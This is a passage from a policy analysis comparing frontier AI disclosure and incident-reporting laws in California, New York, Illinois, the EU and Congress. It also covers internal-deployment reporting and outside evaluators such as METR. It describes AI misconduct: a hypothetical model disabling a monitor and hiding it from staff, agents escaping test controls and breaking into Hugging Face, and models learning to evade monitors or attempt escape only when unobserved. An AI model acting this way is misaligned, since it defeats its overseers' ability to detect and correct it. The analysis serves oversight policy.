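SB 53 took effect first, on January 1, 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began as a stronger bill. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred companies from releasing models that posed certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) reports that New York also dropped an audit requirement after months of negotiations that industry heavily influenced.

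The amending bill, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repealed the original article, replaced it with one that closely follows California's law, and moved the start date to January 1, 2027. The new text is now in the state code, as Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* shows. Some older summaries of the act therefore describe duties that no longer exist.

Illinois kept the audit requirement in its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. Most of the act takes effect in January 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor begin a year later, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

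The EU's AI Act sets legal duties for developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and the Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to meet them. Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies that do not sign must still comply with the Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the Code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 | EU Code of Practice |
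|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit January 1, 2028 | Duties under the Act from August 2, 2025; fines from August 2, 2026 |
| Who is covered | Developers above 10^26 operations; most duties only with revenue above $500 million | Same as California | Same as California | Signatories whose models have systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10^25 operations |
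| Published documents | Safety framework; transparency report at release | Same as California | Same, with machine-readable risk summaries and a redacted audit report | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce risk |
| Reports on internal use | Confidential summary of risk assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company sets | Every three months, or on a schedule the state office accepts | Every three months, or on a schedule the state agency accepts | No separate periodic report |
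| Incident deadline | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger to life | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger to life | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger to life | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Audits | None | None | Independent audit every year | Outside testing of models, with exceptions; no yearly compliance audit |
| Whistleblower rights | No retaliation against safety staff; anonymous channel at large developers | None in this law | Similar to California | Promise not to retaliate; EU whistleblower law |
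| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Under the Act, €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher |

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the state laws and finds that they have transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting in common. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds signs of a wider consensus that developers should adopt and publish frameworks, also citing bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. Connecticut uses California's thresholds in a whistleblower protection law that took effect in October 2026.

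California requires a developer's framework to describe how the company "approaches" ten subjects, from danger thresholds to security. New York requires it to describe "in detail" how the company "handles" the same ten, which should make a vague framework harder to defend. California's 15-day clock starts when a developer discovers an incident. New York's 72-hour clock can start as soon as the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so the developer cannot gain time by putting off a formal decision. New York also created an office that can write new rules and consider additional reporting duties, while SB 53 gives California's emergency office no comparable general power.

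SB 53 requires all developers of frontier models to publish a report with their web address, a way to contact them, the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and the results, how much outside evaluators were involved, and other steps they took under their framework. The report can omit the amount of training compute, the sources of data and the principles the model learned to follow, and a company could comply with a few pages. The law encourages developers to publish more, and a system card that contains the required information counts as the report.

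"Catastrophic risk" also has a narrow definition in the three states. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaping the control of its developer or user, or committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision. A thousand separate frauds that each cost $2 million would cause $2 billion in losses, but none would qualify. A cyberattack that a person carried out with a model's help and supervised closely would not qualify either. The narrow definition keeps the laws focused on the worst outcomes, but it lets developers leave ordinary harms, which are much more common, out of their assessments.

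Unlike California, the EU directs disclosure mainly to regulators rather than the public. A signatory normally sends a full safety report to the European AI Office before putting a model on the market, including a description of how it intends the model to behave. The public gets a summary only when one is needed to assess or reduce the risks. European officials may therefore learn more about a released model than officials in California do, but the European public isn't guaranteed as much information as Californians are.

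### One model under SB 53

Suppose a company called Northlake had revenue of $2 billion in 2025. On January 12, 2026, it begins training Heron, a model with a trillion parameters, on 20 trillion tokens. The formula gives 1.2 × 10^26 operations, so Northlake is a large frontier developer from the first day of training. Its safety framework must already be on its website, but SB 53 does not require the company to tell anyone that the run has begun. If Northlake planned to sell Heron in Europe, it would have to notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model would pass the EU threshold.

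Pretraining ends in March. On April 10, Northlake's testers discover that Heron can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected software, a capability that crosses a danger threshold in the company's framework. Northlake must now do whatever its framework promises, because SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its own policy, but it does not have to announce the discovery.

Northlake gives Heron to all its researchers on April 15. The framework must explain how the company reviews risks before it uses a model extensively in-house, but the law sets no standard for passing the review. On May 20, staff find that Heron has disabled a monitoring program during ordinary work and hidden this from them. Such deception counts as a critical safety incident if it happened outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. If both are true, Northlake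 has until June 4 to inform the California Office of Emergency Services. If the company reasonably decides that the risk has not increased, it does not have to report anything.

On June 30, the office receives Northlake's quarterly summary of its assessments of internal use. A few officials might know about Heron by now, but journalists could not obtain the summary or the incident report by requesting them, because both are exempt from the state's public records law.

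In early July, Northlake gives an outside laboratory access to Heron for testing. This does not count as deployment, because SB 53 excludes access given mainly to develop or evaluate a model. On July 20, the company lets 12 software firms use Heron to look for flaws in their own products. This is deployment, even though ordinary customers still cannot buy Heron, so Northlake must publish its transparency report by that day. The public first learns of Heron then, 101 days after the testers found its most dangerous ability and 96 days after researchers began using the model.

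The line between testing and use may be hard to draw. When Mythos Preview leaked in March 2026, Anthropic said early-access customers were already trying it. Under SB 53, the due date for a report on such a model depends on whether customers have it mainly to evaluate it or to do work with it.

People might never learn about the incident in May. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed, but the report will combine their details and omit the companies' names.

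### Choosing what triggers disclosure

Northlake could have told the public about Heron sooner under other rules. The table shows when each rule would have produced the first public notice, assuming the quarterly summary was public.

| Trigger | First public notice | Days after testers found the capability |
|---|---|---|
| First observation of the capability | April 10 | 0 |
| Internal deployment | April 15 | 5 |
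| End of the quarter | June 30 | 81 |
| Release to outside users | July 20 | 101 |

Disclosure at first observation gives defenders the most time, but the date in the table is too exact, because a capability rarely appears on a particular day. Heron might succeed once in 50 attempts in March and once in three in April, and better instructions might have produced the April result in March. The first result may also be wrong, as OpenAI feared with one of GPT-6 Astra's scores. If companies had to announce every early sign, the many false alarms might lead people to stop paying attention. Allowing a short period for checking, perhaps a week or two, would reduce this problem and shorten the warning only slightly. The incentive not to test is a more serious problem, so the rule would also need to require tests at fixed points in training.

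Internal deployment is easier to date, since a company's records show when staff got access. It is also when the model can first cause trouble outside a test. But a developer may give its staff several snapshots of a model within a few weeks. A notice for every snapshot would make the important ones hard to find, and a rule that applied only to "extensive" use would let the company decide what was extensive. A company could also avoid the rule by calling a large group of users a testing team. Basing the rule on the number of people with access, or on the computing power they use, would leave less room for interpretation. Disclosure at internal deployment would still put the company at a disadvantage, because rivals would learn about its new model months before they could buy access to it.

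A fixed calendar gives a company no reason to avoid testing and no way to postpone a report by delaying a launch. It suits subjects that involve the whole company, such as security. The cost is old information. If a capability is equally likely to appear on any day, then

average wait = T/2 + w

where T is the time between reports and w is the time it takes to write one. With quarterly reports that take a month to prepare, the average wait is 2.5 months. With annual reports it is 7 months. If scores on the capabilities index rise by 1.25 points a month, a developer's models gain about 3 points during the shorter wait, slightly more than the gap between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview. At twice that pace they gain about 6.

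If disclosure is due at public release, nobody can dispute the date. By then the company has finished most of its tests, outsiders can compare its report with the model, and rivals learn little from the report that they would not find out anyway. July 20 is soon enough for a customer deciding whether to use Heron, but too late for a software maintainer outside the group of 12, who may need weeks to fix flaws that some users can already find. A release rule also gives a company that fears publicity a reason not to release its best model. If Northlake used Heron only for its own research, SB 53 would never require it to publish a report on the model.

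## Reporting on unreleased models and serious incidents

A rule that takes effect at release works well if companies build models mainly to sell them. But a developer can also benefit from a model without selling it, by having it write code, run experiments and help train the next model.

A model can also cause harm before its release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) explains that a thief could steal a powerful model's weights, staff could misuse the model, or it could pursue goals that its developers never intended. METR wanted companies to forecast a model's capabilities before training it and to test for dangerous ones much earlier.

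Delaying a public release does not reduce these dangers. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment*, written in July 2026, warns against such delays unless the company also delays development and internal use. By then Anthropic had kept Claude Mythos from the public for four months. A delay like that protects people from malicious customers, but meanwhile the developer can keep improving its models and outsiders fall further behind.

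SB 53 requires large developers to send California confidential summaries of the risks from using their models internally. But neither that law nor the EU Code of Practice specifies which facts a developer must reveal, so a company could tell officials very little in its summary.

### What a report on internal use could contain

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, by Jacob Charnock and three co-authors, lists questions to fill this gap. The paper counts a model as internally deployed if the model does sensitive work inside the company, such as AI research, producing training data, testing other models or maintaining key infrastructure. Earlier writers mostly used the term for models that nobody outside the company could use. Charnock and colleagues dropped that condition because outsiders need to know how closely a company supervises such work, whether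 or not customers can use the same model. The questions cover capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance.

On capabilities, a developer would report how its internal models relate to its public ones, how they score on a few tests of programming and AI research, and how much of its in-house computing power for running models goes to the internal ones. Outsiders could then estimate how fast the company is progressing and trace a flaw from one model to its successors. But rivals could also learn of a new training run long before release and speed up their own work. Charnock and colleagues suggest telling regulators first and the public after a short delay, and publishing relative figures instead of exact amounts. Relative figures would hide the size of a company's budget, but rivals could still see a sudden shift toward internal research, which is the change most likely to make them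 speed up.

Usage covers the tasks that models perform, how long they work without a person steering them, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. These details help outsiders judge how far a mistake could spread, since a model that works alone for days can do more damage before anyone notices than one that stops every few minutes. But they could also reveal valuable working methods, and a company may not want the public to know how little its staff supervise the models.

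The share of changes that people review is appealing because it is a single number, but it can mislead. A rough estimate of the harmful changes that get through is

missed = N × p × (1 − r × d)

N is the number of changes, p is the share that are harmful, r is the share that people review, and d is the chance that a reviewer catches a harmful one. If two companies each make 10,000 changes, 10 of them harmful, the one with the lower review rate can be slightly safer. One company reviews 90% of its changes quickly and catches half of the harmful ones it reviews, so on average 5.5 get through. The other reviews only 60% but catches 90% of the harmful ones it reviews, so on average 4.6 get through. Charnock and colleagues sensibly ask for the reviewing method too, and suggest that later reports could track the defects that reviewers find.

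A report on safety mitigations would describe the company's monitoring systems, how hard it has tried to defeat them, and how its models score on tests for misaligned behavior. Outside experts can find weaknesses that a developer has missed. David Rein of METR, for example, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. But publishing details of the safeguards could also help a thief, or a model trying to avoid its monitors. Models learn from text on the internet, so a public description of a monitor could end up in the training data of a model it is later used to monitor. Charnock and colleagues would therefore let companies describe publicly how they shape a model's behavior, but show the specifics of their safeguards only to trusted outsiders. Rein's work supports this, since he needed access to the systems, not just a published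 summary.

Finally, a company would report on governance: which uses of its models it forbids, how many people have access and how senior they are, how staff raise concerns, and how often it revises its rules. These answers would show whether a small group controls the strongest model, which was one of Kokotajlo's main worries. But a company that must publish its failings has a reason not to look for them, and one with poor rules could excuse them by pointing to a competitor whose rules are worse.

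Charnock and colleagues recognize that companies may resist answering everything, so they would start with four questions:

- Which worrying behaviors does the company monitor, and how would it respond to them?
- How do its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public models?
- What safeguards apply to internal models?
- What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how?

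The answer to the question about abilities would probably help the public most. Software maintainers would have learned from a short answer about Mythos Preview in March 2026 that models' hacking ability had jumped, and the answer would not have revealed how to reproduce it.

A developer would report every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change. Charnock and colleagues prefer a separate report to a section in a system card, because a card might leave out research that did not contribute to the released model. They also cite the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's proposal that companies update a report whenever a change undermines their earlier safety case. If little has changed, a short confirmation would do, which would save work but still let the developer decide what counts as significant.

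We can be less sure that the answers would be honest. Charnock and colleagues accept that outsiders could not easily verify a report, but think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because regulators could later use the written record against them. That seems optimistic. METR could tell that Anthropic's public August report understated the company's acceleration because it had also read the private version. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, suspects that a determined company could game any risk report, however it was specified. He points out that Anthropic wrote a framework to comply with SB 53 that is separate from its main safety policy.

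In October 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation, which criticized SB 53 for lacking standards, proposed that firms disclose to the federal government how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, 2026). At the time, Jay Clayton's federal task force was shaping the government's relationship with developers.

The proposal covers the subject METR spent eleven weeks studying at Anthropic. If every developer had to report on it, officials could see whether other companies were also speeding up. But they would need common measures. A company could truthfully report that AI writes nearly all its code, and officials would still learn little about how much faster its models were improving.

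Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) wants more than disclosure. In a September letter to Senate leaders, it and other organizations complained that companies had not been fully transparent about losing control of unreleased models. The organizations asked for independent evaluations before both internal deployment and public release, and for binding government safety standards.

### A waiting period before a model helps build its successor

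In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legal "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successor without human involvement. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a company would initially have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to advance its next frontier models. A qualified agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt. Amodei would also require a risk assessment whenever a company starts training a frontier model or using it internally.

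The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period. That is less than a quarter of the shortest delay that Amodei, its chief executive, recommends for the industry. He said that even a short delay would keep a new model from starting work on the next generation immediately, and that Anthropic might lengthen it.

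Two days after Amodei's essay appeared, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested an amendment in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (Patel, 2026). It would bar developers from using a model to help build its successor until the model had been publicly available for at least 90 days. Patel expects the rule to help developers learn more about their models' faults and to help governments and the public realize sooner what AI can do. He also thinks it would weaken the race between companies and stop the leader from gathering too much power.

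A company could complete Amodei's waiting period without telling the public anything. Patel's amendment turns the waiting period into a demanding disclosure rule, since people could try the model themselves instead of relying on the developer's description.

Heron, the invented model that Northlake gave to its researchers on April 15, illustrates the difference. Suppose that Amodei's period started that day, and that Northlake opened Heron to everyone on July 20 instead of to 12 software firms.

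| Rule | Earliest date Heron could help build its successor |
|---|---|
| SB 53 | April 15 |
| Anthropic's 14 days | April 29 |
| Amodei's 60 to 90 days | June 14 to July 14 |
| Patel's 90 days after public release | October 18 |

Northlake could avoid most of the extra delay by releasing Heron sooner. If it released Heron on April 15, Patel's period would also end on July 14. This is a weakness in his plan, because every week a company spent testing a model before release would delay the model's use in research by a week. A law could require a minimum period of testing before release, to reduce the temptation to release early.

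Both plans also depend on a clear definition of "helping" to build a model. For example, a tool that runs experiments faster is useful both for safety research and for making models more capable. Under Amodei's exemption, a company could build the tool as safety work and then use it to make its models more capable.

### Will companies stop releasing their best models?

Patel expects the internal-public gap to grow, both because models are improving faster and because he thinks companies will wait longer to release them.

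Launching a model takes time and effort away from building the next one. A company has to build safeguards and an interface, arrange secure hosting with its cloud partners, consult its lawyers, and train the model for jobs that have no use in AI research, such as designing slides. Patel also thinks companies may fear a political reaction once each release threatens another group of workers, while secret research would attract less attention. And a company that expects to reach superintelligence first may consider today's sales unimportant by comparison.

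Some evidence supports Patel's forecast. The Straits Times reported in late November that Anthropic had recently paused general releases of new frontier models, although it had also delayed full internal use of one. But developers need a lot of money to train models, and a developer that keeps its best model private may lose customers to close competitors that release theirs. The forecast is therefore more convincing for a company with a long lead than for today's closely matched leaders.

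### Is a model unsafe for the public also unsafe for AI research?

Patel argues that if the best internal models are too dangerous to release, as some people think, they are even more dangerous in the data center, where they help create their successors. He says that if a company's monitors cannot catch a model helping someone make a biological weapon, they cannot be trusted to catch a group of AI agents tampering with the next model's training data. He thinks the problems a company must solve before releasing a model to the public are a subset of those it must solve before letting a model build another.

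This argument is persuasive for models that might act against their developers. A customer's copy of a model normally has no access to the systems that train the next one, and a fault that spreads to a successor may be very hard to remove. A company that withholds a model because it does not trust the model's own behavior should not give it access to those systems.

The argument is much weaker for misuse. A model that faithfully follows instructions could be safe with a few hundred researchers, whom the company knows and can check on, but dangerous with millions of strangers, some of whom want to hurt people. Keeping the model from the public removes that danger, even if the model would never sabotage anything. So the problems of public release overlap with those of AI research but are not a subset of them.

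Patel does account for misuse. He would give companies time to build safeguards, and would let Anthropic use Mythos for research if the public had Fable, the version with stronger restrictions. This answers much of the objection, but it also makes the public trial less informative, because people would be testing the restricted version while the company's researchers used the other one. Patel would even let the public version refuse to do frontier AI research, and if it did, 90 days of public use would reveal little about how the model behaves when it does that work. Wide use can still expose general faults, as it did with the sycophancy in GPT-4o, which OpenAI's testers had missed.

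He suggests those refusals because rivals, especially foreign ones, could otherwise use the released model to improve their own AI while its developer was still waiting. But users who can get past a model's refusals to help with weapons may also be able to get past its refusals to help with AI research. Competitors could also train on its ordinary answers. A rule that applied only in the United States would impose the whole delay on American companies and give some of the benefit to others.

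Patel welcomes the burden of launching products because it would slow the cycle of self-improvement. But the burden would not fall equally. OpenAI and Google already serve huge numbers of users, while a company like Safe Superintelligence would have to create a product just to continue its research.

A limited release might keep more of the benefit at less risk. The developer could give several hundred outside researchers and security specialists access to the version its own staff use for the full 90 days. These outsiders could test it on AI research and publish what they found. Most people still could not try the model, so this would inform public debate less, but it would produce better evidence about the danger that concerns Patel most.

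### How the Hugging Face incident became public

The public learned of one serious incident involving an unreleased model because the developer announced it. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had escaped its controls during a security test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code.

Thubron's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident sparks bipartisan bill* reports that OpenAI identified the models as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that it had not yet released. Outsiders therefore also learned from the announcement that a stronger model existed. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’* reports that the company was working with Hugging Face to investigate.

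The news quickly reached policymakers. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's top technology adviser, received a briefing on the disclosure, and Senator Mark Warner spoke with OpenAI employees, according to IBTimes UK's *US Lawmakers Push AI 'Kill Switch' After Horrifying 'Rogue' ChatGPT Incident*. Two House members introduced a bill that Thursday. Advocates of transparency hope disclosures will prompt this kind of action, but OpenAI made this one voluntarily.

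OpenAI also wrote the account that people were reacting to. Thubron notes that some skeptics blamed careless engineering and others suspected a publicity stunt. CNA reported in September that outside researchers had since identified more incidents allegedly involving agents linked to OpenAI, so the July announcement may have described only part of the problem. Anthropic reported that some of its Claude models had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests.

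No US law clearly required OpenAI to tell the public. California's SB 53 was the only one of the three state laws in force, and an event counts as a critical safety incident under it in four cases:

- Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk causes actual harm.
- Loss of control over a model causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and thereby shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

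News accounts of the intrusion mention no injuries, so it could probably qualify for reporting under SB 53 only as deception, and even that is debatable. The agents got past OpenAI's controls, but they did so during a security test, and getting past controls is not obviously the same as deceiving the people who built them. If SB 53 did require a report, OpenAI would have sent it confidentially to California's emergency office, and the public would have learned nothing from it.

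European law also leaves doubt about which incidents developers must report. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the European AI Office without undue delay. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that this duty depends entirely on what counts as "serious". The Act defines the term mainly by results such as death, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure. If a model escapes but causes little damage, its developer might therefore not have to report the escape, even if it reveals a dangerous ability.

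### The gaps in US incident reporting

The United States has several laws that can force a company to disclose an incident, but legislators wrote most of them for other problems. CNA's September explainer describes the main federal and state rules:

| Rule | What triggers it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Securities rules | A listed company decides that a cybersecurity incident is material to investors; it then has four business days to disclose | Private companies, and dangerous behavior that does not affect investors |
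| State data-breach laws | Someone gains access to certain personal information | Incidents that expose no personal information |
| Federal Trade Commission's consumer protection powers | A company misleads people about the safety of its products | Incidents that the company has made no false claims about |
| California's SB 53 | A critical safety incident | Most incidents in which nobody is hurt |

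OpenAI was a private company in July, so the four-day securities deadline did not apply to it. Anthropic has had to follow that rule since it went public in November. But the company must first decide whether an incident matters to investors. A model that escaped from a test and was caught within an hour might not affect the share price, even if it had shown an ability that worried the company's safety researchers.

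The largest gap is for near misses. A developer that discovers alarming behavior in testing may have no clear duty to disclose it if the behavior has not yet harmed customers or investors or exposed personal data. A warning is most useful in these cases because there is still time to prevent harm.

### The bills in Congress

Several House members have tried to close this gap. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act about a month before OpenAI's announcement. He also joined Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, on the AI Kill Switch Act, which followed the announcement. The broader FRONTIER Act, from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, also covers audits and safety assessments.

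| Bill | Examples of what a developer must report | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Reporting Act (H.R. 9477) | Resistance to shutdown, stolen weights, ability to speed up AI development without people | 7 days | Introduced June 25, 2026; in the House Energy and Commerce Committee |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Escape from a secured environment, deception outside designed tests | 72 hours | Introduced June 2026; Trahan is revising it |
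| AI Kill Switch Act | Resistance to shutdown, hiding from monitors, at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage | 15 days | Introduced July 23, 2026 |

Moran's bill focuses most directly on early warning. Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence* reports that the Commerce Department would decide which models are capable enough to cover. Developers would have to report certain dangerous abilities even if no model had used them to harm anyone. For the most serious reports, Commerce would have 48 hours to notify congressional leaders. A company could send what it knew within seven days and add details later, so it would have less excuse to wait for a full investigation.

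PolicyRisk's *AI Incident Reporting Act* puts the maximum penalty at $2 million per violation, with each day counted as a separate violation. Under this bill, federal officials would probably have heard about the Hugging Face incident within a week, but because the reports would be confidential, the public would still have depended on OpenAI for information about it. LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) lists Moran as the only sponsor and records no progress since the bill went to committee.

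The Kill Switch Act would also cover a model that pursues an unintended goal outside controlled testing. The July incident started inside a test and ended in another company's systems, so OpenAI and the government might have disagreed about whether it counted as outside controlled testing. A rule based on where the damage occurred would avoid that dispute.

The FRONTIER Act is clearer about escapes, since each one would require a federal report within 72 hours. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, considers how this could change developers' behavior. No networked system is perfectly secure, so a company that wanted fewer reports would have to stop its models from trying to escape. It could make them safer, or it could accidentally train them to try only when nobody was watching. Officials would see fewer reports in both cases, so a drop in reported incidents is weak evidence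 of safety unless someone checks how well the company's monitoring works.

Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Trahan's new version would widen incident reporting and require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement. That would be close to what Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed in October. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. The roundup also describes a new House caucus on AI safety that plans to use its members' contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies to assess incidents quickly. The caucus cannot compel anyone to answer, so it will learn only what those contacts are willing to share.

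The Senate has concentrated on a different idea. In September, Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would give developers a "duty of care", requiring them to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. The Commerce secretary could demand proof of those steps and send auditors, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Officials might discover an incident this way, but only if they asked at the right time, whereas a duty to report would require developers to tell them. Senator Maria Cantwell's separate policy framework includes such a duty, covering loss of control, dangerous cyber abilities and unsafe self-improvement, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

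According to sources in Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (2026), the Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar bill was the only one with a chance of passing before 2027. By November, Cruz was talking about finding common ground in the next Congress, WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* reports. Trump has preferred "self-policing", and in September the heads of the leading AI companies signed a largely voluntary accord with him, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Democrats will control both houses from January, but to enact a law they would need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto.

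Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which would require developers to report major safety incidents to the Commerce Department but would override some state laws on incident reporting (Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill*, 2026). Any bill that this Congress does not pass will expire in early January and have to be reintroduced. New York's and Illinois's incident rules take effect on January 1, so developers will probably be reporting to three states before they have to report to a federal agency.

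## Checking that what companies say is true

Almost all of these reports start with a developer describing itself. It designs most of the tests, interprets the results, writes the document and removes whatever it considers too sensitive to publish. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* summarizes a keynote in which Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI evaluation organization Humane Intelligence, said this practice can produce biased results.

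Anthropic publishes more than most companies, but it also chooses what to leave out. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company wrote that it cannot share all the information relevant to its safety work, because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as details of compute and training, is commercially sensitive. The reasons are sensible, but readers cannot tell whether the company applied them fairly. The public version of its August risk report made its research seem to be accelerating more slowly than it was, though nothing in the report was obviously false.

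SB 53 lets California penalize a large developer that breaks its own safety framework, but the state has to learn of the violation first. ARI complains that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance. It expects enforcement to rely on press reports, whistleblowers' tips and the attorney general's suspicions, which would catch only fairly egregious cases. If a company quietly skipped a test it had promised to run, journalists would see no sign of it, so the evidence would have to come from employees or from outsiders with access to the company.

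### How METR made its Frontier Risk Report

Outside evaluators have usually tested one model at a time, around its public release. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, instead covered the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally between February 16 and March 16. METR designed the exercise to repeat at regular intervals, whether or not a company had a new model to release.

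Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the text a model writes as it reasons toward an answer). The companies also answered a questionnaire and supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how quickly the technology was improving. METR's evidence included six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenge tasks, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). It also used published system cards and incidents that companies had reported to it privately.

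METR sorted this evidence into means, motive and opportunity: what harmful actions the agents were capable of, whether they might attempt them, and whether the companies' safeguards would stop them. It wrote a private report for each company, which then decided what non-public information METR could reveal. METR then wrote a public report about all four companies. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments, but they had no right to approve or block the report.

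METR concluded that internal agents could plausibly have started small operations without human permission, though not ones that would survive a serious effort to shut them down. It expected the danger to grow within months.

The lack of a veto was an improvement, because some earlier agreements had required METR to submit its reports for approval. But it applied only to this project. Although METR could publish without OpenAI's consent in May, METR (2026) disclosed in June that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post about GPT-5.6 Sol. Readers therefore cannot rely on an evaluator's name alone to judge how independent a particular assessment was.

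METR acknowledged that a company in its pilot could withdraw at any point before approving its information for publication, and that METR would not tell the public if one did. Readers therefore cannot rule out that a fifth company took part and left. The option to withdraw also gave every company some leverage, since METR had reason to worry that a dispute would lead a company to leave.

The companies could remove or anonymize any non-public information about themselves. METR noted a redaction only when it considered it highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, so the report left out some interesting supporting details without noting it. METR stated that nothing important to its conclusions was missing except where the report said otherwise, but readers have to trust METR on that.

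METR also held back to preserve its relations with the companies. It contested relatively few redactions, and it sometimes dropped unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to its main findings. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies, so the public learned something about the industry from the report but little about which developer was the most careful. That is a significant loss, since people used restaurant grades and emissions data largely to compare businesses.

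METR stands by its conclusions despite all this. One reader commented under its summary that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. That is true of a voluntary pilot, because METR could not make a company take part, and a report with one participant would have revealed much less than one with four.

### The promise of embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with continuing, employee-like access inside a developer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic in September to giving evaluators this access and called on governments to require other frontier companies to do the same. The evaluators would check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both how it trains its models and the finished products. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised similar access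 on September 12.

Amodei compared the arrangement to banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. But an AI company can choose which evaluators to invite and can send them away, while a bank has no such power over its supervisors, who work for the government.

On September 18, the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organizations that includes METR, published an open letter setting out terms. More than 200 researchers have signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, one of the pioneers of modern AI. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) and The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) give the main conditions:

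- An AI company should not own or govern its evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make any payment depend on the findings.
- Evaluators should keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest.
- Each company should take in several organizations with different expertise, and let them say publicly where they disagree.
- Evaluators should have the same access to systems, data, tools and offices as the company's own assessors, and should be able to reach its board.
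- They should be free to publish their findings, methods and terms of access without retaliation.

The White House accord that AI companies signed later that month includes a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The one-page text does not explain how such reviews should work.

The companies and evaluators then argued over what evaluators could publish. Amodei had said evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence". But Anthropic and OpenAI were both still seeking strict control over publication as late as October 5, according to two people who spoke to Reuters for *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets made public*. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not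 to approve whole reports.

The companies feared that evaluators would carry secrets to a rival, which is reasonable because METR works with several competitors. One proposed remedy was to have company staff observe the evaluators, but that would make it harder for employees to speak candidly with the evaluators. Another was to bar an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. That would protect secrets better, but few organizations have the necessary skills, and nobody could then compare two companies from the inside.

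### What the companies have put in place

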